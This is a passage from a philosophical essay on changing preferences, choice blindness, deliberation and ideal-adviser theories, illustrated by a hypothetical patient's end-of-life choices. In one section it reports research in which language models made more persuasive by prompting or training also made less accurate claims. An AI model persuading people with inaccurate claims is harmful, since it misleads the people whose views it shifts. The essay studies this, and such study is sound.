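The problem also affects people whose job is to give preferences. Companies train AI systems partly on the judgments of paid annotators, who compare two responses and say which is better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators do this and then justify their choices on a separate page. Four times for each annotator, the page showed a response they had not chosen as if it were their choice. The annotators detected 9% of these 200 swaps. Some of their justifications fitted only the response on the page, while others fitted the response they had originally chosen, although they had raised no objection. So a recorded reason can preserve something of the original choice even when the person doesn't notice the swap.

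In most of these experiments, researchers reverse answers that people gave only minutes earlier, about matters in which they have little invested. People correct a swap more often when they were confident of their original answer. According to Grassi and colleagues, children who chose between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. Ana has told her friends for decades that a life without conversation would be no life for her, and a clerical error would not make her forget that. It could much more easily mislead her about why she chose one box over another on a form at 66.

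### Changing one's mind on purpose

In some experiments, researchers give people a reason to reconsider and then observe how they respond. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to satisfy, with money depending on the answer. The rules came from the standard theory of rational choice. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. They report in the online appendix that 60% of people selected all six rules, while 64.5% selected none of the control rules offered alongside them, so most people weren't simply agreeing to whatever they were shown.

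People endorsed rules for choosing between lotteries, but some of their later choices broke those rules. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, people could revise the choice or withdraw their support for the rule, and many revised the choice. The experimenters had supplied the reason before the change, so they knew what it was. This makes the result better evidence of reasoned change than an explanation someone gives afterwards.

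*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that some people may regard their own violations of a rule as rational and keep them on purpose, so a violation is not necessarily a mistake. People may also defer to a rule because an economist presented it as a serious one. Letting them withdraw their support for the rule reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

A doctor could do something similar with Ana at 68. He could read out her standing request for every treatment and her later remark about a life without conversation, then ask whether both still hold. She might change the request, say that she didn't mean the remark so literally, or say that she sees no conflict because most people on ventilators recover. In each case, the doctor would know what she was responding to. If she changed the request and a note recorded the exchange, a later doctor would have much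 better evidence of reflection than a form with a different box ticked would provide.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling to produce considered changes of view on a larger scale. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together to talk in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend doing this at America in One Room, while a control group of 844 people only answered the surveys. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans who took part moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most.

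The control group makes it likely that the weekend caused these changes, but it can't show which part of the weekend did. People might have learned facts, heard new arguments, or grown fond of the strangers at their table and wanted to agree with them. Fishkin argues that information causes much of the change, because participants who learn more tend to change more. But an attentive participant will learn both the facts and what the rest of the group thinks. Organisers could separate the two effects by giving some groups the briefing material without the discussion, and others the discussion without the material.

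The organisers also choose the briefing material and try to have people from opposing sides approve it. Ana had no such safeguard when her nephew chose which patients to tell her about. The method makes it easier to see what people were responding to, though someone still has to decide what counts as balanced.

Long-term studies of patients lack this kind of control, but they concern the preferences at issue in Ana's case. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles, of which 24 had enough data to calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same. In 17 of those 24, the share was above 70%. Preferences were more stable among people who were seriously ill and among those who had planned their care in advance. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, which suggests that Ana's preference at 70 was of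 the more stable kind.

People who had planned ahead had more stable preferences. This may be because reflection settles preferences, but people who already know what they want may also be more willing to fill in the forms. Durability is poor evidence of reflection, since a preference can last for years whether a person has thought it through or never thought about it again.

Nine of the studies in the review looked at whether people's preferences changed when their health did, and they found no consistent relationship. This is harder to explain if most changes come from learning, since we would expect bad news about a person's heart to affect what treatment she wants. Much of the change may be noise, as in the kidney study. Or bad news may make some people want aggressive treatment and others want to stop treatment, and the two responses cancel out in the averages. To find out, researchers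 would have to ask each person what the news meant to her, and Robinson and colleagues found in a more recent review that few studies do.

### When a chatbot does the persuading

A conversation with an AI system leaves a complete transcript, so researchers can examine everything in it that might have changed the person's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. They measured how far participants' views moved and used the transcripts to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

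Some prompts made models up to 27% more persuasive, and further training for persuasion made them up to 51% more so. These methods worked largely by getting models to include more information in their arguments. But they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, so a larger shift in opinion did not indicate more accurate claims.

A model that tries to include as many facts as possible may run out of true ones and start making them up, and the number of claims may be what persuades people. So this result doesn't show that people find falsehoods more convincing than truths. People who changed their views may have reasoned sensibly from what they took to be evidence. If a change counts as reflective whenever information explains it, their new views would count as reflective even when much of the information was wrong.

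Researchers could measure how much the false claims contributed by using a version of the withdrawal test, in which they tell people which claims were false and see how far their views move back. If people told only about trivial errors moved back just as far, they would probably be reacting to having been misled rather than to losing particular evidence.

Suppose a chatbot had talked Ana into comfort care at 70, and the transcript survived. Her doctors could examine each claim the chatbot made, which they can't do with ten years of her nephew's remarks. But they still wouldn't know which claims had persuaded her, or whether she had given in because she was tired of arguing.

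### Recording the reasons as well as the change

*Full-Stack Alignment* criticises approaches that work only with preferences and proposes "thick models of value" instead. These models would include why a person values something and how it connects with other things they care about, so that a system could distinguish a change the person made by reconsidering what matters from one that came from outside pressure. The paper describes such models as "still mostly theoretical".

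The moral graph is one of the few attempts to build something like this. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried it with 500 Americans in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). Participants considered how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. An AI interviewer asked each participant what would matter in a good response and summarised the answer on a card, which described a value as a set of things to pay attention to when choosing. Participants then read about people who had moved from one value to another in the same situation, and judged whether each person had become wiser. The graph has an arrow from one value to another when enough participants judged that the move made the person wiser.

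About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the final graph was fair. These figures measure satisfaction, not whether participants could tell a gain in wisdom from a change that merely sounded like one.

The cards are the part most exposed to choice blindness. Someone talks for a few minutes, a machine writes a polished summary on a card, and the person has to say whether it captures what she meant. The experiments suggest that many people will accept a subtly wrong summary, and that some will then begin to hold the view it describes. Researchers could measure this by altering the meaning of some cards and counting how many people object. They could also have people write down their reasons before they see the summary, so that the two could be compared.

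The judgments about wisdom are less exposed to this problem, because participants assess someone else's change and don't have to remember their own choices. But the way the story presents the change can still influence them. Saying that a woman "came to see" that comfort mattered more than survival implies that she learned something. Researchers could test for this by telling the same story in both directions, with equally flattering wording, and checking whether participants still favour the same value. Asking more people reduces the effect of errors that vary from person to person, but not of a bias that everyone shares.

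Even an accurate moral graph would not show Ana's doctors how she changed. Suppose most people agree that someone becomes wiser when she stops wanting to survive at any cost and starts wanting to stay in touch with the people she loves. Ana may have changed in this way by thinking about her friends, or her nephew may have frightened her into it with his stories. The graph has the same arrow in both cases. It can show that other people approve of her new value, which is evidence about the value but not about her reasons for adopting it.

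For those reasons, the doctors would need something Ana said herself, and they could treat it as a hypothesis to check. If she says at 70 that she refuses ventilators because she couldn't bear to be unable to talk, her doctor can ask whether she would accept one that let her speak, and whether she would refuse a treatment without tubes that left her permanently unable to speak. Her doctor can ask both questions a few weeks apart and in different words. If her answers fit the reason, it probably matters to her, even if she first thought of it while trying to explain a box that someone else had ticked. If they don't, the doctor can ask her again while she can still answer.

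## Whether preferences you can foresee should guide you now

Suppose Ana is 60, can still speak for herself, and has a model that correctly predicts what she will want at 70. Usually she could ignore its predictions and wait, but some choices have to be made now. For example, her insurer offers two policies and won't let her switch later. One covers intensive care and the other a nurse at home. She wants the first, but the model predicts that at 70 she will wish she had the second.

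Whether this gives her a reason to buy the second policy depends partly on why her preference will change. If it will change because she learns something, she would be foolish to ignore it now. It is much less clear why her preference at 70 should take priority over her preference at 60 if she will come to want different things for their own sake.

### If Ana will only learn

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) argues that you should trust a future self who differs from you only in knowing more. Arntzenius compares her to a friend who shares all your beliefs and cares about the same things as you, to the same degree. If the friend learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, and can only advise you what to do, Arntzenius argues that you should surely take the friend's advice.

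The general principle he proposes is Desire Reflection. It requires that the desirability of an option to you now equal what you now expect its desirability to be for you later:

$$Des_{t_1}(X)=E_{t_1}\big(Des_{t_2}(X)\big)$$

*Des* is how strongly you desire *X* at a given time, all things considered. *E* is the average of the strengths your later desire might have, weighted by how likely you consider each one at the earlier time. Both desires must be for the same option, so you can like bananas today and know that you will like oranges better tomorrow without violating the principle. You violate it if you want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that by tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

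Violations can lose you money. In another of Arntzenius's examples, you have a standing order for orange juice. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead in two days, but you know that tomorrow you would pay 10 cents to change it back. If a merchant accepts both payments, you end up with the same juice and 20 cents less. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and refuse the first offer, but he still finds such foreseeable switches worrying. His own argument requires only a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, under which learning alone should never produce a violation.

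For someone who expects only to learn, the principle follows from the rules of probability. Let *s* stand for the facts that determine how an option turns out, such as the state of Ana's heart, and let *u*(*X*, *s*) be her score for option *X* if those are the facts. The value of *X* to her now is

$$V(X)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(X,s)$$

Now list the pieces of news she might receive, *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, exactly one of which will arrive. After news *Eᵢ* she will replace *P*(*s*) with *P*(*s* | *Eᵢ*), which gives *X* a new value *Vᵢ*(*X*). The average of these later values, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of news is, comes to

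$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,V_i(X)=\sum_s\Big[\sum_i P(E_i)\,P(s\mid E_i)\Big]u(X,s)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(X,s)=V(X)$$

The sum in square brackets equals *P*(*s*), because her present probability for any fact is the average of the probabilities she might have after the news. Her scores *u* stay fixed throughout, and she must expect to update her beliefs correctly.

Ana's earlier scores were 100 for recovery, −50 for dependence and 20 for comfort care. Suppose that at 60 she thinks treatment for a serious illness at 75 would give her a 0.6 chance of recovery, so its expected score is 40. A scan at 70 will show whether her heart is sound, and she thinks the probability that it is sound is ⅔. If it is sound, her chance of recovery would rise to 0.8 and treatment would score 70. If it is failing, her chance would fall to 0.2 and treatment would score −20, so she would prefer comfort care. The average of the later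 treatment scores, weighted by probability, is ⅔ × 70 + ⅓ × (−20) = 40, the same as her present score.

So Ana can know that she has one chance in three of changing her mind, but she can't expect the scan to lower her score for treatment on average. If she expects a lower average, she must expect something besides learning to affect her score. Suppose the model predicts that she will give treatment a score of 16 when she is 70, and Ana believes it. She should first check whether the forecast is evidence about her chances. If, for example, women of 60 tend to overestimate how well intensive care works and find out later, she can lower her own estimate today, which will move her present score towards the forecast. If she has made every such correction and still expects a score of 16, she expects her values to change, or her reasoning or memory to get worse.

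This test can miss a change in Ana's values, because her expected score may stay the same if her dread of dependence is as likely to shrink as to grow. The test also usually requires a common scale for her scores at 60 and 70, and Arntzenius grants that such comparisons may make no sense. It doesn't require one when she is certain that her preference will reverse. If treatment is ahead now and behind in every future she thinks possible, it is behind on average whatever scale she uses at 70.

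The derivation also assumes that Ana's choice is not itself evidence about the facts *s*. Arntzenius uses Newcomb's puzzle to show what can happen when it is. Mary may take box A alone or both A and B. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a predictor who is right nine times in ten expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, so taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = $2. Suppose Mary sees into the boxes after choosing and can't quite remember her choice. Whatever she sees, she will now rate taking both $1 higher than taking A alone. She could foresee this reversal, even though it comes only from learning something. Causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they bring about, favours taking both from the start, so Mary's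 preference never reverses. Arntzenius counts the foreseeable reversal against the evidential theory.

The 2008 blog post *Desire Reflection* replies that such reversals can be harmless. In its example, a $1 lottery ticket gives Mary an even chance of $1,000, and without a ticket she has only a tiny chance of winning through an administrative error. Later she hears whether she won but can't remember whether she bought a ticket. Whatever the result, she will hope that she didn't, because she would then be a dollar better off. Buying the ticket was still sensible. If she won, it was probably because of the ticket, and in hoping she didn't buy one, she ignores what would have happened without it.

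Ana could be in the same position. If she recovers from pneumonia and can't remember the ward, she may hope that she managed without a ventilator. She may hope the same if she is dying. Even if a model could predict that hope perfectly, Ana would still have no reason to refuse a ventilator that might save her life.

### A forecast that is right nine times in ten

Suppose Ana needs a new heart valve at 60 and has to choose between a new design, A, and an older one, B. Long-term results for A will come out when she is 70. There is a 0.9 chance that they will show A to be safe, in which case she will put it ahead of B by 0.1 because it is slightly quieter. There is a 0.1 chance that they will show that A tends to fail, in which case she will put it behind by 10.9. The expected gap is

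$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 10.9=0.09-1.09=-1$$

so A trails B by 1 today. A model that predicts she will prefer A at 70 has a 90% chance of being right, and she should still choose B. Nine times in ten, she will later wish she had the other valve, but only slightly. The tenth time, the older valve may save her life.

If *q* is the chance that the forecast is right, the forecast favours A only when 0.1*q* > 10.9(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above about 99.1%. If the forecast were certain, Ana should choose A now, because she would know the results will be good. This fits the version of the principle that *Desire Reflection* defends. On that version, supposing that learning will lead you to value an option at *x*, you should value it at *x* already.

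A forecast can also be informative without changing what Ana should do. If she had thought good and bad results equally likely, the gap would have been −5.4. A model that raised the chance of good results to 0.9 would narrow the gap to −1, but B would still be ahead. She needs the model to estimate how much better or worse each option will look to her, and a model can predict her ranking with high accuracy without estimating this.

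### Foreseeing different values

The argument from the better-informed friend fails if Ana's basic preferences will change. A friend who knows more than you but cares about different things may give you advice that suits him rather than you.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives one example in which a predicted preference seems to outweigh a present one and another in which it does not. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so it would be odd to pay. Fernando's scheme lets him irreversibly commit 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to, but he knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit.

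A distinction in Bykvist (2007), *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, helps explain the difference. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that you want something only if you will still want it when you get it. Erik's wish for a thrilling ride is probably like this. Ideals don't have this condition. Someone who wants to be honest in twenty years wants this even if she will have stopped caring about honesty by then. If Ana wants treatment at 75 because she expects to enjoy being alive, the forecast that she won't want it matters to her. If she believes, as her father did, that a decent person fights to the end, she may take the same forecast as a warning that she will weaken.

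Derek Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian responds to a forecast in this second way. In Pettigrew's retelling, a young socialist nobleman stands to inherit vast estates and wants to give them to the peasants who farm them. He has watched other young socialists lose their ideals and fears that he will too. So he signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it even if he asks her to, and years later he does ask.

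Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the older man can't release her because he is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young man who received the promise. On this reading, the young man correctly predicted what he would later want and was entitled to prevent himself from getting it.

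But readers may side with the wife because they want the peasants to have the land. Suppose instead that a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, and he later becomes a socialist. If Parfit's explanation is correct, the older man again can't release her from the promise. Readers who are less sure of that here were judging the first case partly by the merits of the young man's cause.

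The explanation also raises a problem in Ana's case. Suppose that at 60 she makes her sister promise to insist on every treatment, whatever Ana says later. If the woman on the ventilator at 70 is a different person in the sense that matters, the younger Ana has made a decision about somebody else's body, whereas the nobleman's land would at least have gone to people who needed it.

### Whether a later desire is a reason today

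Thomas Nagel took foreseen desires much more seriously than the young nobleman did. He argued against the theory, which goes back to David Hume, that all of a person's reasons come from her present desires. According to *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001), Nagel objected that on this theory Ana could have a reason at 60 to do something she knows she will later have a reason to undo, and might have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) discusses his example of a desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow. If the desire will be gone by tomorrow, it seems irrational to go to any trouble today to get the fruit.

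Nagel concluded that reasons are timeless. If it would be good for Ana to be free of pain at 75, that is already a reason for her to act at 60. If she ignores it, she treats her future self as less real than her present one. This explains well why people should save for old age even when they feel no urge to. It is less useful when Ana at 60 and Ana at 70 disagree about what would be good. A timeless standard would have to rank fighting on against dying in comfort, and MacIntosh notes that Nagel didn't know what the standard contains.

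MacIntosh defends Hume's side. He considers someone who will inevitably lose one value as she matures biologically and gain another that conflicts with it. On his account, a value gives her reasons only while she has it. She should therefore act on the old value now and the new one later, and she never has to act on both at once.

He thinks the forecast can still matter to her decision. She may now want her future desires to be satisfied, as someone might want her later self to have a drug she will crave. Satisfying a later desire can also be a means to what she wants now. A writer who isn't hungry buys food because hunger would keep her from writing this afternoon. And a later desire can interfere with a present plan. In one of MacIntosh's examples, someone most wants a demanding career but foresees a strong desire for children that would probably ruin it. She does better to train for a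 less demanding career. Similarly, if Ana expects to cancel all her hospital appointments at 70, cover for intensive care is a poor purchase even by her standards at 60.

The problem with this view is clearest in the case of someone who doesn't care about her future. Suppose Ana is such a person, and could spare herself a month of agony at 75 by signing a form today. MacIntosh has to say that she has no reason to sign unless signing would serve something she wants now. The pain would be as bad for Ana as for anyone else, even if, as he can reply, people like her are rare. Parfit complained that theories of this kind can't explain why future reasons have authority in the present, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right.

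Most people want their later lives to go well. That wish gives Ana a reason to take the forecast into account, but it doesn't settle whether to judge "well" by her standards at 60 or by those she will have at 70.

### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she had. A fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should conceive a child now because she would love it and be glad she had it. The first argument looks sensible and the second looks terrible, although they have the same form.

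Both seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It says that if you reasonably believe that you will later have a reasonable preference for something, and that you won't be in a worse position to judge, then you should prefer it now. Harman argues that the principle is false. The young mother's later preference would be reasonable because she would love that particular child. But at fourteen she doesn't love him yet, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer it. Unlike Arntzenius's better-informed self, the older mother has gained an attachment as well as information.

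The girl would be glad either way, since if she waited she would love a different child. Harman thinks this doesn't fully explain the problem, because being glad either way might suggest that both choices are reasonable, and she thinks having the baby at fourteen isn't. Comparing how glad each choice would make someone doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. Yet she would be intensely glad to have had the baby, and only mildly satisfied at having been prudent if she hadn't.

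Harman still thinks her own reasoning about the paper was good. She would be glad she had worked on it because that was the better choice. Expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a sign that it is the better one, and so a reason to believe one should make it. The sign is misleading if the gladness will come from false evidence, from love for someone the choice brings into one's life, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. If the model predicts that Ana will be glad of the home nurse, she should ask why. She might be glad because home care turned out to be as good as she had hoped, or because she had grown attached to the calm woman she had become. Only the first reason is much evidence that she should buy the policy. Forecasts about ventilators have a further problem, because only survivors can report being glad of one.

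But to separate good signs from bad ones, Harman needs a way to judge which choice is better without relying on what the person will prefer. In her other main example, parents are deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. She accepts that they could later reasonably prefer that their child had grown up deaf, but she argues that they should choose the implant because deafness limits a person's possibilities. She acknowledges that this is controversial, and some deaf advocates firmly reject it. Ana's case raises the same difficulty, because people who know all the facts still disagree about whether a longer fight is better than a quieter death.

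### Judging each life from the inside

Bykvist tries to do without an independent standard. He considers people whose preferences depend on which life they lead. A philosopher would prefer Oxford if he moved there, but would prefer being a folk fiddler in Sweden if he did that instead. Another person would prefer being single if married and being married if single. Predicting these people's preferences doesn't settle what they should choose.

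Suppose Ana can stay in the city near a large hospital or move to a village by the sea. A positive score means she favours a life, a negative score means she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent. The scores follow one of Bykvist's cases.

| | Score for the city life | Score for the village life |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she lives in the city | 0 | −2 |
| Ana, if she lives in the village | 8 | 6 |

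Ana prefers the city to the village wherever she lives, so it seems natural to conclude that the city is better for her. But she would like her life in the village and feel mostly indifferent to her life in the city. It also seems natural to say that a life is good for someone if and only if she favours it while leading it. By that standard, the village life is good for Ana and the city life isn't. A life that isn't good for her can hardly be better for her than one that is, so the two ideas contradict each other.

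Bykvist gives up the first. He compares Ana's score for each life with the score she would give the other if she were leading that one instead:

$$w \text{ is better for her than } w' \iff u_{w,w}>u_{w',w'}$$

The first subscript is the life she is leading, and the second is the life she is scoring. The village scores higher, 6 to 0. This approach is attractive because Ana will live only one of these lives, and it seems irrelevant how she would have felt about the village if she had never gone there. It also shows that Ana could have a model that correctly predicts her preference between the two lives and still not know which would be better for her.

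*The Desire Machine* objects to principles of this kind using the example of a machine that makes people want whatever happens. Its users would favour their lives enormously and lose any motivation to change anything. If a life is better the more the person living it favours it, everyone should use the machine. Judging by the desires people have beforehand avoids this result, but it makes almost any change look like a mistake, including giving up childhood desires. The paper's solution is that satisfying a desire benefits someone more when its object is worth desiring, which brings back the independent standard.

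Bykvist has a partial reply, because his model allows theorists to count only rational and autonomous desires, and desires produced by the machine might not qualify. But Ana could achieve something similar through what Elster called character planning, by teaching herself over many years to want only what she is likely to get. Her new desires would be hard to call less than autonomous, and many people would still doubt that the most resigned life is the best one. Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life, so he leaves open how to treat a life in which Ana wants one thing at 60 and another at 70.

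### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew's book is about people like that Ana. He proposes that when people choose, they use a weighted average of the values they have had, have now and will have:

$$V(X)=\sum_t \alpha_t\,U_t(X)$$

*U*ₜ is the person's score for *X* at time *t*, and α is the weight she gives to her self at that time, with the weights adding up to 1. If the choice would change her, the later scores are those of the person she would become.

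One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Suppose she has always scored police work at 2, but would score it at 18 after some years in the job. She scores conservation work at 6 throughout. She should join the police if her later self's scores get more than a quarter of the weight, which is (6 − 2)/(18 − 2).

Ana can make the same calculation. If her dread of dependence grows as it did before, treatment scores 40 at age 60 and 16 at age 70, while comfort care scores 20 at both ages. With equal weights, treatment averages 28, so she should still buy the intensive care policy, even though the model correctly predicts that she will wish she hadn't. She should choose the home nurse only if the older Ana gets more than five sixths of the weight. On this approach, an accurate forecast of later preferences always counts, but it often isn't enough to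 change the decision.

Pettigrew also uses the average to explain what is wrong with asking whether you will be glad of a choice. Suppose you now score a bleak novel and a frothy one at 5 each. If you read the bleak one, you will be miserable and score it 3 and the frothy one 1. If you read the frothy one, you will be cheerful and score it 9 and the bleak one 7. You would be glad of either choice, but if your present and later scores count equally, the frothy novel averages 7 and the bleak one 4. Asking whether you will be glad compares only the scores you would give the two books after reading one of them. It leaves out your present scores and the fact that you would give the frothy novel a 9 after reading it, but the bleak one only a 3 after reading that.

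To set the weights, Pettigrew uses Parfit's idea that people can care more about selves more closely connected to them through shared memories, beliefs and values. A past self can also earn some weight for sacrifices that benefit the present self. Because similar values count as a connection, Fernando can give less weight to his retired self, who wants to keep the money. This also limits how much influence that self can gain by wanting the money more intensely. If Ana's dread grew until treatment scored −60 at age 70, the older Ana would need only a fifth of the weight to change the decision. But her values would also be further from those she held at 60, so she would get less weight. Whether this loss of weight cancels the effect of her stronger dread depends on how quickly weight falls as values diverge, and on whether anyone can compare the scores of two selves at all.

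The main trouble with weighting by similarity is that it gives little weight to future selves who have improved. A young man raised among bigots may foresee that he will lose his contempt for foreigners if he moves to a port city. His values will be far from his present ones, so on this view he has a reason to give his kinder self little weight. Pettigrew could answer that the young man would mostly be learning that his beliefs about foreigners are false, and that he should treat the predicted change as evidence today. This seems right about the young man, but it doesn't cover a change that involves no new facts, as when Ana's dread grows for no reason she can name.

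In that case, Ana at 60 and Ana at 70 can both follow Pettigrew's rule correctly and still disagree about the policy. If each gives her current self 90% of the weight, Ana at 60 scores treatment at 37.6 and buys cover for intensive care. Ana at 70 scores it at 18.4, just below comfort care, and wishes she had the nurse instead.

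## Whether what you would want after ideal reflection has authority

Ana at 60 and Ana at 70 disagree about treatment, but neither knows everything relevant or has fully thought the matter through. Perhaps her doctors should follow neither and ask what she would want if she had full information and reflected without making mistakes. On this view, if a model could predict this idealised preference, her doctors would have a reason to act on it, even if Ana would say something different on waking.

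Everyday cases make the view attractive. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, observes that however thirsty he was, he would no longer want to drink from a glass if he learned it held poison. He would also stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases the new desire seems to be better than the old one because of the information. If Ana would refuse a ventilator only because she believes that nobody ever comes off one, her refusal is like the wish to drink, since correcting the belief would remove it.

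### What counts as ideal reflection

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings to mind the facts that bear on a desire, as vividly as she can, at moments when they could affect it. She may use any fact supported by the science and public evidence of her day. Nobody may reward her, scold her or use their prestige to sway her. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

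Brandt thought that many desires come from conditioning, for example through generalising from one untypical case, and that repeatedly thinking about the facts would weaken them. Suppose Ana can't bear the thought of hospitals after her friend died on a ward. If she kept picturing the many patients who go home from that ward, her aversion might fade.

But facts can change a desire without being reasons to change it. Suppose Ana wants a heart operation, but would lose that desire if she repeatedly pictured a saw cutting through her breastbone, even if she pictured dying without the operation just as vividly. Brandt would have to call her desire irrational, although she had always known how surgeons open a chest. He could accept this, since he wasn't trying to capture what people ordinarily mean by "irrational". *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) includes him among philosophers who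 offer such accounts as revisions of ordinary thinking about value.

In Peter Railton's version, from the 1980s, the informed self is an adviser. Ana's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking Ana would want the actual Ana to want. Because the two are in different situations, the informed Ana may want something for the actual Ana that she doesn't want for herself. She doesn't need a second opinion about her heart, since she already knows what is wrong with it, but she would want the actual Ana to get one.

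In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a collective version as an answer to what a superhumanly capable system should aim for. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky proposes that the system should act on what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.

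He names three problems he expects with this extrapolation. Spread means a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and muddle means they contradict one another. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would agree about the box at once, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, Fred would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

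The system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would consider how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the system to require much more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. People would probably still disagree about how long to fight a fatal illness, so his proposal would presumably leave Ana's choice open.

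Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stay closer to the person by suggesting that an AI system could infer what she would come to want if she thought harder. In the earlier example, Ana judged treatment by picturing three possible futures, and a system could rerun her reasoning with a hundred. It would need to know which features of her thinking are limitations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers could give it a long list of known biases but might leave out an important one. If they left out the tendency to dwell on vivid events, the system would treat Ana's horror at one bad story as evidence of what she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, Ana may have no preference about some treatments until she thinks about them, and a system that did the thinking would be forming her preference for her.

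### Whether anyone could take in every life

To advise Ana well, her ideal adviser has to know what each option would be like for her. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the hope for a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could see all her possible lives as she would see them while living them. Rosati doubts that anyone could occupy this point of view.

In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains Rosati's argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, which is also a choice about which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely from one sort of person to the other that no settled personality would be left to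 prefer either life. Ana's adviser would likewise have to understand, from the inside, both a woman who finds meaning in every extra month and one who has stopped counting months.

Sobel raised a related problem in 1994 with the example of first kisses. An adviser who has been through many of them can no longer experience one the way someone who has never kissed anyone would, so the order in which the adviser tries out lives changes what each is like. Making the adviser forget each life before starting the next solves this, but an adviser who has forgotten the lives can't compare them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove help shape people's "capacity to value in the ways that we do".

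Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to accounts that require complete information. An account could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This is more promising for Ana, whose doctors need to compare only a few options. But she can't know beforehand how she would feel about dependence after years of it, and that may be what matters most to the comparison.

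A commenter who calls himself Eliezer, apparently Yudkowsky, answered Sobel under the blog post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubts that people have to judge a life as they would while leading it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was wonderful, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He wants the adviser to predict what each life would be like but judge it by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire.

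This avoids having to live every life in turn. But it makes ideal reflection less useful for settling the dispute between Ana at 60 and Ana at 70. If her basic preferences differ at those ages, each adviser judges by the values Ana holds at that age, and the two advisers could know all the same facts and still disagree.

Rosati also argues that even if such an adviser could exist, it might have no authority. To understand how much a blunt woman hurts her friends, her adviser must feel for them. The woman herself may lack that empathy and not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants it. Railton's version helps with the pie example, because a sensible adviser who loves chocolate would still want the person who hates it to order something else. It helps less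 with the blunt woman, since her adviser may want her to change.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If Ana admires people who can let go, her adviser should take that admiration into account even while Ana is terrified. The reply works for anyone who has an ideal she fails to live up to, but not for the blunt woman if she has never wished to be kinder.

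### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

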